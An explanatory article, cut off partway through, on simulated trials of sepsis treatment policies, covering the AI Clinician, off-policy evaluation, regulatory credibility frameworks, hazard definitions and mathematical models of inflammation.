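# Simulated trials of critical-care treatment policies, and whether they can serve as a first safety test

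## Why treatment policies are tested on simulated patients

A simulated trial, also called an in silico trial, compares treatments on virtual patients instead of people. It uses a computer model, called a simulator, that takes a patient's current state and a treatment and calculates the patient's next state. Each virtual patient is one set of values for the model, such as heart strength, infection size and starting blood pressure. In critical care, the branch of medicine for people whose organs are failing, these trials often test a treatment policy, which is a rule for which treatment to give, and how much, in each state a patient may be in. A policy can be a doctor's written protocol or a trained AI model that takes in a patient's measurements every few hours and outputs a dose.

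### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Much of this work concerns sepsis, organ dysfunction caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), the international treatment guideline, reports about 49 million cases and 13 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide each year. In sepsis, the immune system releases large amounts of signalling molecules that make blood vessels widen and leak. Blood pressure then falls because the vessels are wider and hold less fluid. In septic shock, the most dangerous form, fluids alone no longer keep the pressure up. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on safety and accountability.

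The two main ways intensive-care staff treat the fall in pressure are to refill the vessels with intravenous fluid or to narrow them with a vasopressor, a drug such as norepinephrine. Both can do harm. Komorowski (2019), in *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis*, a doctoral thesis by an intensive-care doctor, notes that a litre of the usual salt solution adds only about 200 mL to the blood plasma. Much of the rest ends up in the tissues, where it causes swelling, and about half of all rapid infusions fail to raise the heart's output. Vasopressors may not work when the vessels are too empty, and doctors who use them have to watch for organs short of blood. Staff reassess the patient every hour or every few hours and decide on both doses again, and each decision affects the patient's condition at the next one.

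The official advice on sepsis is itself a simple policy. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggests giving at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. It recommends norepinephrine as the first drug and an initial target of 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. For patients aged 65 or older, it suggests a target of 60 to 65 mmHg. The panel rates the quality of the evidence as low for the fluid volume and very low for the order of treatment. For patients whose circulation is still poor after the first 30 mL/kg, it accepts either generous or sparing use of further fluid.

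Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) have since tested that choice by randomising 1,000 patients with early septic shock, at 51 sites in three countries, to receive either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital. Fewer patients in the early-vasopressor group had fluid on the lungs (0.6% against 5.0%). Recruitment alone took four years, and the trial compared only two policies, both of which left the pressure target to the doctor. A policy that sets two doses every four hours, separately for hundreds of kinds of patient, has far more possible variants than trials could ever test.

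### Deriving a policy from hospital records

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy by rewarding the outcomes of its successive decisions. It suits problems in which the result arrives long after the choices that led to it, as survival does in sepsis. The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues derived from the records of patients other doctors had already treated. They presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), and Komorowski's thesis describes its construction in full.

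The team took 17,083 adults with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and set aside a fifth of them for testing. They cut each stay into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar vital signs, laboratory results and other measurements, and each group became one "state". The team divided each drug's doses into five levels, which makes 25 treatment combinations.

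| Level | Fluid over four hours (mL) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | up to 50 | up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50 to 180 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| 4 | 180 to 530 | 0.22 to 0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Next they counted how often patients in state *s* who received dose *a* turned up four hours later in state *s′*. These counts give a table of probabilities, *T*. A patient who was alive 90 days after admission earned the policy +100 points and a patient who died cost it 100. Nothing in between earned anything, because no one knows the right blood pressure or urine output for a given patient, and treatments that improved such measurements in earlier trials sometimes worsened survival. The value of a state under a policy π is then the score to expect from there on:

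$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

Here *R* is the reward, and γ, set at 0.99, makes a reward count slightly less for each step of delay. The algorithm starts from a random policy, calculates these values, assigns each state the dose with the highest expected score, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

Counting the two end states, discharge and death, the table has 18,800 pairs of state and dose, and 72.5% of them never occurred in the training records. Rare pairs are nearly as much of a problem. If one very sick patient happened to recover after an odd dose, the algorithm will treat that dose as effective for patients in that state. Komorowski therefore deleted every pair with five or fewer occurrences, which limited the policy to doses that doctors had given repeatedly in the same state.

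On held-out patients, the thesis estimates a score of 51.9 for the doctors' policy and 87.7 for the AI Clinician's. Ignoring the small discount, these scores correspond to a 90-day mortality of about 24% under the doctors, which is close to the actual rate, and about 6% under the AI Clinician. If these estimates were right, a new schedule for fluids and vasopressors, two old treatments, would have prevented three deaths in four. That is very hard to believe, because large trials of these treatments keep finding no difference, so the first thing to suspect is the estimation method.

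The 2018 paper also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including Komorowski, drew the same kind of curve for their own RL policy, a policy of random doses and a policy of never treating anyone. All three curves had the same shape. Sicker patients get more drugs and die more often (confounding by indication), so patients on small doses do well whatever the policy. Most of the dose levels lie close to zero, so patients whose doses match a policy's tend to be those on small doses.

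### What records cannot show

An algorithm can lose a million games while learning to play a board game, but learning to treat septic shock by trial and error would kill patients. Even a finished policy may contain bad advice that nobody has noticed. Gottesman and colleagues found that standard RL on sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive care, and many had died. With no untreated patients for comparison, the algorithm scored the untried option higher.

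The records contain only each patient's outcome under the treatment they actually got. Doctors' expectations may have influenced even that outcome. Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?*, warn of self-fulfilling prophecies, in which earlier decisions shape the outcomes that an algorithm later learns from.

Off-policy evaluation is the statistical way round this. It estimates how a new policy would perform from records of patients treated under another. Its most common form, importance sampling, gives every recorded patient a weight:

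$$w=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Each fraction divides the probability that the new policy would have chosen the dose the patient received at step *t* by the probability that the doctors would have chosen it. Patients whose care resembled the new policy count for more. If the new policy puts all its probability on one dose at each step, a single mismatch during the stay reduces the patient's weight to zero.

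In an invented example, 1,000 patients each have three treatment decisions, and the policy being tested gives everyone a vasopressor every time. Doctors chose a vasopressor half the time for the 400 patients with very low blood pressure, and one time in ten for the 600 whose pressure was only mildly low. About 50 of the 400 will have received the drug at all three decisions, each with a weight of (1/0.5)³ = 8. A patient in the mild group who received it three times has a weight of (1/0.1)³ = 1,000, but there will be only 0.6 such patients on average, usually none or one.

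| Mild-group patients who match the policy | Survival, dividing by all 1,000 patients | Survival, dividing by the sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 60% |
| One, who lived | 124% | 89% |
| One, who died | 24% | 17% |

Dividing by the number of patients gives an estimate that is correct on average across many sets of records, but it can give an impossible result for a single set, such as 124% survival. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. The estimate still depends heavily on one patient, who carries 71% of the total weight.

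Much the same problem occurs with real records. Of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study, on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those 25 were also atypical, with stays of 3.7 four-hour blocks compared with 13 for the whole group. A policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice retained only 167 patients. Under one of the weighted estimators, never treating anyone scored best, because the only patients who matched that policy were those whom doctors had judged well enough to go without treatment.

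For the evaluation, Komorowski modified the AI Clinician to choose its preferred dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. This keeps every patient's weight above zero. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 doses, each dose a patient received that differs from the preferred one makes the patient's weight more than 2,000 times smaller than a matching dose would, so the result still depends on the same few patients.

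Researchers also have to estimate the doctors' probabilities, at the bottom of the fraction, which adds another source of error. If doctors in the invented example really used vasopressors in the mild group two times in ten instead of one, the weight would drop from 1,000 to 125. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) reports that neural networks gave badly calibrated estimates of these probabilities on sepsis data. A much simpler method, which looks up the most similar past patients, gave better estimates and improved the evaluation.

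Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Position* (2024), a critique of RL for treatment decisions, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of algorithms changed with the evaluation metric and with how the researchers set up states and rewards, and random policies sometimes beat the trained ones. In *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a 2026 thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, three techniques produced policies that looked clinically sensible, giving more vasopressor at low blood pressure and less at high. Two estimators then scored the policies: weighted importance sampling, and fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the long-run reward of following a policy. The scores varied widely and their confidence intervals overlapped. One of the three policies only imitated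 the doctors, so an evaluation that cannot distinguish it from the others gives little help in deciding whether a new policy is an improvement or a danger.

Researchers still use these methods because they lack a better way to score a policy on old data. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) applies weighted importance sampling to 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor database, and resamples them 10,000 times to get a confidence interval. Resampling measures how much the estimate depends on which patients were in the records, but it cannot make up for a lack of patients treated the way the new policy recommends.

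### Running the policy on virtual patients

A simulator avoids the matching problem because any virtual patient can receive any dose. The same patient can go through the same night under each policy, and testing a dangerous policy harms no real patients.

Komorowski ran a small trial of this kind on the AI Clinician, using the table of transition probabilities to simulate patients who moved from state to state until discharge or death. Each scenario had 2,000 runs. When every dose came from the doctors' policy, 19.37% of the simulated patients died, averaged over the 750 starting states. When the AI Clinician chose the first dose and the doctors' policy all the later ones, 17.87% died. When the first dose was the doctors' most common one, 19.27% died, almost the same as under the doctors' policy alone.

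A gain of 1.5 percentage points from one four-hour decision would be large, and it was highly significant in the thesis's statistical test, but the simulator was the same table of counts from which the algorithm had derived the policy. If a chance recovery or an unrecorded difference between patients made some dose look good in the table, the policy would choose that dose and it would also do well in the simulation. This is a form of model error, the difference between a simulator's behaviour and that of real patients. More runs would narrow the margin of error around 17.87% but would not correct it. Komorowski did not regard the table as a stand-in for a patient, and wrote in the thesis that medicine has no high-fidelity simulator on which to test such a policy without risking lives.

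Physiologists can build a simulator without treatment records by writing its rules from what they know of inflammation and the circulation. A group led by Gilles Clermont did this in 2004 to simulate trials of anti-TNF drugs, which block an inflammatory signal. Such a model can in principle predict how a patient would respond to a combination of doses that no doctor has tried. Treatment records cannot show whether the prediction is correct, because they include no patients who received that combination.

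Before a clinical trial, evidence about a new policy can come from patient records, animal experiments and simulations. Records describe real patients, but only under the care they received. Researchers can give animals the new treatment and measure its effects, but a young, healthy animal with an induced infection is a poor model of a 75-year-old with heart failure and pneumonia. In a simulation, researchers can test any treatment on any patient the model can represent, as many times as they like, but all the results depend on rules that someone wrote or fitted beforehand.

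## Stating the question and the unsafe outcomes before the simulation

Before anyone runs the simulator, the people who commission the trial should write down the decision the results will inform, the exact version of the policy, the patients who would receive it, the comparator (the treatment the policy has to match or beat) and the results that would count as unsafe.

The question should name the exact version of the policy, because "AI Clinician" covers at least three: the original, the slightly randomised variant that Komorowski built for evaluation, and a version that the team retrained in 2022 with safety penalties. A good result for one does not carry over to the others. The choice of patients matters because doctors sometimes keep blood pressure unusually high deliberately, for instance after a bleed around the brain, and a rule that suits most patients with sepsis would be wrong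 for those patients. The comparator matters because recorded care includes lapses made under time pressure, so a policy can do better than recorded care and still do worse than the written guideline.

### Matching the checks to the risk

The most developed method for this comes from mechanical engineering. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) set it out in *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard for physics-based models of medical devices, known as V&V 40. ASME (2026) now lists the standard as VVUQ 40, with "uncertainty quantification" added to the name, but still links to the 2018 edition. ASME's new worked example is about metal fatigue in part of an artificial knee, so a team testing a treatment policy has to adapt the steps itself.

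The method starts from the question of interest, which is a real-world decision someone has to make. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a talk for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Pathmanathan (2024) warns against questions about the model itself and questions as broad as "Is the device safe?" For a dosing policy, a usable question would be whether version 3 of the policy keeps blood pressure above 65 mmHg in adults with septic shock at least as well as nurses who follow the unit's protocol.

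The next step is to write the context of use, a statement of what the simulation will contribute to the answer. It lists the outputs that count, the source of the main inputs, and any animal, laboratory or patient data that people will weigh alongside the simulation.

Model risk then depends on two judgements, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the simulation relative to the other evidence, and it is high if the simulation is the only evidence. Decision consequence is the harm that would follow from a wrong answer. It depends only on the question, however small a part the simulation plays. For example, if a team wrongly decides that a dosing policy is safe, patients come to the same harm whether the mistake came from a simulator or a laboratory test.

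Model risk determines how much checking the simulator needs. The standard divides that checking into 13 "credibility factors", as described in *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* (Parvinian, Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2019), a review by FDA scientists of simulators for automatic critical-care devices. Some factors concern verification, which tests whether the software solves its equations correctly. Others concern validation, which compares the model with real data that nobody used to build it. The last two concern applicability, or how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. For example, validating a simulator on healthy volunteers over one hour may provide little evidence that it is accurate for critically ill patients over three days.

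The team sets a goal for each factor, ideally before collecting any data, and higher risk calls for a more demanding goal. For the number of test samples, the levels range from a single sample to a statistically relevant number. If the simulator doesn't meet its goals, the team can improve it, gather more evidence or narrow the context of use. Narrowing is legitimate, but the team then answers a smaller question than it began with, and its report should state the smaller question.

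### The regulator's version

FDA's guidance of the same title (2023) adopts this approach for simulation evidence that device makers submit. The first three of its nine steps are the question, context of use and model risk described above. In the next three, the manufacturer chooses the evidence, sets the goals and argues in advance why the planned evidence would be enough. The manufacturer can ask FDA to comment on this plan before doing the work. After the tests, it has to judge again whether the evidence it obtained is adequate, and report on the simulator's credibility separately from the simulation results.

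FDA went beyond V&V 40 mainly because the standard assumes that engineers can validate a model with controlled laboratory tests, which is possible for a metal implant but not for a patient in septic shock. The guidance therefore lists eight categories of evidence, including comparison with animal or clinical data. One category, population-based validation, is useful for virtual patients. Modelers compare the spread of results across the virtual group with the spread in a real population, without matching individuals. Another category is calibration, which is evidence that the model fits the data used to tune it. Pathmanathan treats calibration as a complement to validation.

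FDA does not set a required level of evidence for any type of submission. At FDA's webinar on the guidance (2024), Brent Craven, one of its engineers, said that the final verdict on a model is often a matter of justification and that even V&V 40 gives no way to calculate it. So a manufacturer must show its reasoning under the framework, and a reviewer can still disagree with it. Another panellist, Finn Donaldson, said that simulation could in theory replace all clinical testing for the highest-risk class of device, but called it "a hard road to travel".

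*Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* (2024), by researchers from FDA, industry and universities, adapts the guidance to simulated trials. Its main addition is to split the trial into six submodels and check each one alone before checking the whole. For a vasopressor policy these would be:

- the device, here the policy and the infusion pump;
- the patient's circulation;
- the two connected, with each dose changing the pressure that the policy reads next;
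- the group of virtual patients;
- the clinicians, who may delay or override a dose;
- the link from the simulated measurements to a clinical outcome such as survival.

Separate checks matter because errors can cancel out. If a simulator exaggerates the effect of norepinephrine and its virtual patients are also too sick, their average blood pressure may closely match hospital records. A policy that gives larger doses than the doctors did would then look better than it is. The sixth submodel is often the hardest to establish. Without it, the trial can report only a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for survival but does not reliably predict it.

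The 2024 framework also provides scales for judging risk. Model influence has six levels, from none to high. Harm has five levels of severity, up to sudden death, and five of probability, of which "probable" covers 1% to 10% of patients. A flawed policy that caused one extra death per 100 patients would have the worst severity and the second-highest probability. Yet if 40% of patients die under usual care, a clinical trial would need about 75,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Since an error of this size would be hard to detect in a later trial, it is hard to justify a low consequence rating for any decision to put a dosing policy into general use.

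### Simulators that are themselves AI models

The 2023 guidance applies to physics-based, mechanistic and other first-principles models, including physiological simulators. It excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models, so it does not cover learned simulators. For hybrid simulators, FDA's speakers advised manufacturers to separate the parts as far as possible, apply the guidance to the physiological part and consult the agency early about the rest. Scope depends on how the simulator works, so a physiological simulator remains in scope when it is used to test an AI policy, though the policy itself has to meet other requirements.

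FDA has a separate document for AI models, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers drugs and biological products. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it proposes a seven-step process that also ties the checks to a context of use and a level of model risk. FDA issued the document as a draft for comment. Davies (2026), in *The FDA*, still described it as a draft in February 2026, and so does *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, a web page of the agency's drug centre. In January 2026, FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency also released ten joint principles for AI in drug development.

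Neither document seems to cover a learned simulator used to test dosing software, because the device guidance excludes such simulators and the AI draft is about drugs. A team using one can still follow the V&V 40 steps, but should ask the regulator before relying on the result.

### One policy, two contexts of use

Suppose a company has three prototypes of a policy that reads blood pressure and sets the norepinephrine dose. It uses a physiological simulator to choose which one to develop. A year later, it wants to use the same simulator to justify moving to patients without an animal study. Parvinian and colleagues compare two similar uses, and rate choosing a prototype as medium risk and replacing the animal study as high risk. The evidence goals in the lower half of the table are invented for this example.

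| | Choosing between prototypes | Skipping the animal study |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which prototype should go on to animal tests? | Can version 3 go to its first patients without an animal study? |
| Context of use | Rank the three by time below 65 mmHg | Predict how often version 3 breaks its safety limits |
| Model influence | High: nothing else compares them | High: no other evidence |
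| Consequence of a wrong answer | Low: wasted time and money, with more tests to come | High: injury or death |
| Model risk | Medium | High |
| Validation data | Published responses to norepinephrine and a few animal experiments | Independent data from many patients with septic shock, at the doses the policy would give |
| Agreement required | The right direction and rough size of response | Error in predicted pressure below a limit set in advance, for each patient group |
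| Uncertainty | Vary the few most important parameters | Vary all uncertain parameters together and report the worst cases |

Model influence is high in both columns, but the second decision is riskier because its consequences are more serious. Animal tests can still catch a mistake after the first decision, whereas a mistake in the second would directly affect patients.

The first use also tolerates more error because it needs only a ranking. If the simulator overstates the drug's effect by 20% for every prototype, all three will look better than they are, but the best may still rank first. This is less certain if one prototype uses much larger doses than the others, since the error will inflate its results more. For the second use, the company needs the actual number of hours below 65 mmHg, and a 20% error in the drug's effect could turn a fail into a pass.

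If the company ran a small animal study and weighed it equally with the simulation, model influence would fall to medium and the goals could be somewhat lower. Without an animal study, the company also loses measurements that could have validated the simulator. It would need existing data from similar patients who received similar doses, and there may be none if the policy doses in a new way. *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials* suggests planning for this early by using each routine animal or human study to collect measurements that the simulator will later need. US regulators have accepted a simulator in place of animal tests for diabetes devices, but few published models of the circulation have the kind of evidence shown in the right-hand column.

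### Defining the hazards of the AI Clinician

The framework requires a team to decide how reliable its simulator must be, but does not specify which results would make the policy unsafe. Defining those results is difficult for sepsis because experts disagree about the right dose for most patients, although they agree much more that some doses are wrong.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues noted that nothing in the AI Clinician's policy prevented it from recommending an obviously dangerous dose. The group included intensive-care doctors, the AI Clinician's developers and safety engineers from the University of York. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, an underdose and an overdose for each of the two treatments, and counted how often doctors' doses met these definitions at 984,269 decision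 points in the MIMIC-III records. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how full the circulation is.

| Hazard | Decision points at risk | Doctors' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A. MAP below 55, no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. MAP above 95 and the maximum vasopressor dose (over 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
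| C. MAP of 55 or less, CVP of 5 or less and no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D. MAP of 75 or more, CVP of 15 or more, over 10 L of fluid already accumulated, and the maximum fluid dose (over 240 mL an hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

In total, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, at 2.2% of all decision points. (The rows add up to 22,489, possibly because the hazards overlap.) At the same points, the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 unsafe decisions, about 7% fewer. It did better than the doctors on hazards A, B and D, and the difference on C was not statistically significant. The significance test treated every decision as independent, although many came from the same patient, so it probably overstated the certainty of these differences.

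The 54% for hazard A may not measure unsafe care accurately. Either doctors neglected more than half of their patients with dangerously low blood pressure, or the definition also counts reasonable decisions. Festor and colleagues trained a model to predict which patients received these "unsafe" decisions and found that they tended to be less sick, with less organ failure and lower lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply. Doctors may have tolerated a low reading in someone who otherwise looked well. Some of the patients were probably dying and no longer being treated for low blood pressure, even though the team had tried to exclude them. Doctors at the bedside know such things, but the records mostly do not show them. Because some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were reasonable, a pass mark of "fewer unsafe decisions than doctors" is easier to reach than it sounds.

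The team then retrained the policy, subtracting 30 points from its score whenever a decision in the training data met one of the definitions. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The new version made 18,929 unsafe decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors, and recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably to treat patients whose low blood pressure had gone untreated.

That is a modest gain for hazards that *Rewards and reprimands* (University of York, 2022) compared to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. If the retraining kept the original rewards for survival and death, which were 200 points apart, a 30-point penalty equals a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The policy will still choose a forbidden dose when the estimated benefit is larger than that, and sparse records can easily produce such an estimate. A fixed rule that blocks those doses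 would cut the count to zero, but would also block the few that a doctor would order for good reason.

The estimated score fell from 99.5 for the original policy to 90 for the retrained one, compared with 0 for the doctors. These estimates are too implausible to support a comparison, because 99.5 on the original scale would mean that almost every patient survives. Festor and colleagues nevertheless take the scores as a sign that the policy became safer with little loss of performance.

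The study also left out what happens after a dose. The team counted what the policy would recommend in situations that resulted from doctors' treatment, but did not follow patients through the policy's own sequence of doses. They wrote that they relied on expert opinion partly because sepsis has no high-performance simulator for exploring safety limits. A good simulator would show whether a policy leads its patients towards the hazards.

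### Sudden changes of dose

None of the four hazards concerns a sudden change from one dose to the next, which Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) had already studied in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. Half of a dose of norepinephrine leaves the body within seconds or minutes, so a sudden cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sudden increase can send it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Staff therefore raise and lower the dose gradually. Nothing makes an RL policy do the same if it chooses each dose only from the patient's current state. The recommended dose may go from nothing to the maximum when the patient moves into a neighbouring state.

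Jia and colleagues trained a policy on MIMIC-III data using an earlier published method, then counted the patients who would have the largest possible dose jump, between no vasopressor and a typical dose at the top level (0.786 micrograms per kg per minute). Of 2,160 test patients, 57 (2.6%) had such a jump under their doctors, and 756 (35%) would have had one under the learned policy. When the researchers gave the policy information about the previous dose and added a penalty for jumps above 0.75, the number fell to 170 (7.9%), still about three times the doctors' figure.

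The limit did not cover all the dangerous jumps in dose. A typical dose at the second-lowest level is 0.04, and a jump from there to the top is 0.746, just under the penalty threshold. That jump would not be included in the count of maximum jumps either, though for the patient it is practically the same as one. The new policy's doses did become smoother overall, but a policy trained against a limit may end up just inside it, so the limit has to cover dangerous jumps beyond the most extreme ones.

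### Fixing the limits before the run

For a vasopressor policy, the written criteria should at least cover dose jumps, time below the MAP target and total fluid. Total fluid matters even if the policy controls only the vasopressor, because staff give more fluid when blood pressure stays low. The figures below are invented, and clinicians would have to set the real ones.

| Limit | Example of a written criterion |
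|---|---|
| Dose jumps | No change above 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute within 15 minutes, unless MAP is below 50 |
| Time below target | In at least 95% of virtual patients, no more than one hour below 65 mmHg in the first 24 |
| Total fluid | No more than 5 L in the first 24 hours, in any virtual patient |

Meeting one of these limits can make it harder to meet another. A policy can keep the pressure above 65 almost all the time if it is allowed to change the dose abruptly or if staff give large amounts of fluid. It can also avoid all abrupt dose changes by reacting too slowly when the pressure falls. If the team chooses the limits after seeing the results, it can nearly always find one that its policy meets.

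Often there is no natural threshold to prevent this. In another invented example, one policy holds a patient at a steady 63 mmHg for 24 hours, and a second holds 70 but lets the pressure drop to 50 for one hour. With a threshold of 65 mmHg, the first policy leaves the patient below the limit for all 24 hours and the second for one hour. With a threshold of 60, the first has no time below the limit and the second still has one hour. The 2026 sepsis guideline supports both thresholds, depending on the patient's age. Festor and colleagues met the same problem and reported their counts over a range of blood-pressure thresholds. This is good practice because readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the threshold, but a team that needs a yes or no still has to name one threshold in advance.

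The criteria also have to state how many patients may exceed a limit. An average of 30 minutes below target could mean that one patient in 20 spent ten hours there and the others none. A run with no failures is weaker evidence of safety when it includes fewer patients. Even with a perfect simulator, zero failures in 300 virtual patients is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 1%.

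Committing early to the question and the unsafe outcomes matters more in a simulated trial than in a clinical one. Peake and colleagues needed four years to recruit their patients, so nobody could quietly repeat their trial with a different endpoint. A simulated trial may take an afternoon, so a developer can change the threshold, the virtual patients or the policy and rerun it until it passes. No record of the failed runs will exist unless someone has required one. A dated document with the criteria, the policy version and the number of planned runs lets a reviewer see what changed. If the team revises the policy after a failure, it needs to test the new version on virtual patients not used in the revision.

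The criteria also determine which simulators are suitable. Checking the size of a dose jump requires little more than a list of the policy's doses, but checking its effect on the patient requires a model that simulates blood pressure minute by minute. The AI Clinician's transition table uses four-hour steps, so a patient's pressure could collapse and recover between two steps and the policy would still pass.

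## Choosing a simulator built from physiology

All three example limits above concern the circulation, but researchers built the best-known simulators of sepsis to study the immune system. A team choosing a physiological simulator should therefore check its inputs and outputs first. A simulator with no input for fluid cannot test a fluid policy, however good its biology is.

Modellers have simulated inflammation in two ways. Some write differential equations for the total amounts of bacteria, immune cells and chemical signals in the body. Others simulate thousands of individual cells that move about and react to their surroundings. Models of the circulation developed separately and calculate pressures and flows, usually without infection. A few large programs, such as BioGears, combine a circulation model with an inflammation model.

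### Inflammation as differential equations

Clermont's 2004 model represents sepsis as a set of quantities that affect each other, with differential equations giving the rate at which each one changes. From a set of starting values, a computer calculates all the rates, uses them to update every quantity over a small time step, and repeats.

| Quantity | Role in the model |
|---|---|
| Pathogen | Multiplies and activates immune cells |
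| Immune cells | Kill the pathogen, release signals and harm healthy tissue |
| TNF and IL-6 | Signals that strengthen the inflammation |
| Anti-inflammatory activity | Holds back the immune cells and their signals |
| Nitric oxide | Widens blood vessels |
| Clotting factors | Rise with inflammation and add to it |
| Blood pressure | Falls as inflammation builds up |
| Tissue dysfunction | Stands for failing organs, and activates more immune cells |

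Many of the links follow the law of mass action, which says that two things meet at a rate proportional to the product of their amounts. If there are *N* neutrophils (a type of white blood cell) and *P* bacteria, the neutrophils kill *kNP* bacteria an hour, where *k* is a constant. A drug can enter the model in the same way. An antibody that binds TNF adds the term −*k*·*A*·TNF to the TNF equation, where *A* is the amount of antibody, and the change in TNF then affects the other variables in the model.

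Other links level off, because cells can only work so fast. McDaniel, Keller and colleagues (2019), in *A Whole-Body Mathematical Model of Sepsis Progression and Treatment*, reprint the equations of a close relative of the 2004 model, which Chow, Clermont and others fitted to mouse data. The one for TNF is:

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{TNF}}{dt}=\frac{2.97\,N+0.1\,M}{\big(1+(\mathrm{IL10}/0.079)^2\big)\big(1+(\mathrm{IL6}/0.059)^3\big)}-1.4\,\mathrm{TNF}$$

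Activated neutrophils (*N*) and macrophages (*M*), another type of white blood cell, produce TNF. IL-10, an anti-inflammatory signal, slows this production, halving it at a level of 0.079 and cutting it to a fifth at twice that level. IL-6 slows it in a similar way. The last term removes TNF at a rate that halves it every 30 minutes.

The user of such a model supplies the size and growth rate of the infection, the constants for one virtual patient, and the dose and timing of an immune drug. The model returns a curve for each quantity over several days. It does not return "died" or "survived" directly, so the modellers have to define death. *Combined In Silico, In Vivo, and In Vitro Studies* describes a 17-equation mouse model from the same line of work, in which a mouse counts as dead if its tissue damage never recovers and as a survivor if the damage drifts back towards normal.

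These models include blood pressure, but that doesn't make them suitable for testing a vasopressor. McDaniel and colleagues point out that the relation between inflammation and pressure in them is generally empirical. Pressure is one number that falls when certain signals rise, and the model has no heart, vessels or blood volume to explain the fall. A programmer could add a term for norepinephrine that raises the pressure, but the simulation would then only reproduce the drug effect the programmer had entered.

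The data behind the larger equation models come mostly from mice. *Translational Systems Biology of Inflammation* (Vodovotz, Csete and colleagues, 2008), a review by several of the modellers, reports that their mouse model predicted the lethal dose of endotoxin, a bacterial product, without having been fitted to that result. The model at first underestimated how ill mice became after blood loss because it left out the minor surgery needed to draw the blood. When the modellers added the surgery, the simulated signals and deaths matched the experiments. They could find the omission by comparing the model with experiments, but there is less data from human septic shock to compare a model with. Mice are also much more resistant to sepsis than people are (Nallajennugari, Li and Fu, 2026, *New and Emerging Research Models for Sepsis*).

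### Four equations with three possible endings

Large models are hard to understand, so *A reduced mathematical model of the acute inflammatory response* (Reynolds, Rubin, Clermont and colleagues, 2006) uses only four quantities: the pathogen *P*, activated phagocytes *N* (white blood cells that swallow bacteria), tissue damage *D*, and anti-inflammatory activity *C*, which represents substances such as cortisol and IL-10.

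$$\frac{dP}{dt}=k_{pg}P\left(1-\frac{P}{P_\infty}\right)-\frac{k_{pm}s_mP}{\mu_m+k_{mp}P}-k_{pn}f(N)P$$

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=\frac{s_{nr}R}{\mu_{nr}+R}-\mu_nN$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=k_{dn}f_s(f(N))-\mu_dD$$

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=s_c+\frac{k_{cn}f(N+k_{cnd}D)}{1+f(N+k_{cnd}D)}-\mu_cC$$

with

$$R=f(k_{nn}N+k_{np}P+k_{nd}D),\qquad f(V)=\frac{V}{1+(C/c_\infty)^2},\qquad f_s(V)=\frac{V^6}{x_{dn}^6+V^6}$$

Here *k* is the strength of an effect, *s* a steady supply and *μ* a rate of decay. The function *f* is the anti-inflammatory brake, and it appears in all four equations. It weakens whatever it acts on by about a sixth when *C* is at its resting level of 0.125, and by more than three quarters when *C* is at its maximum of about 0.52.

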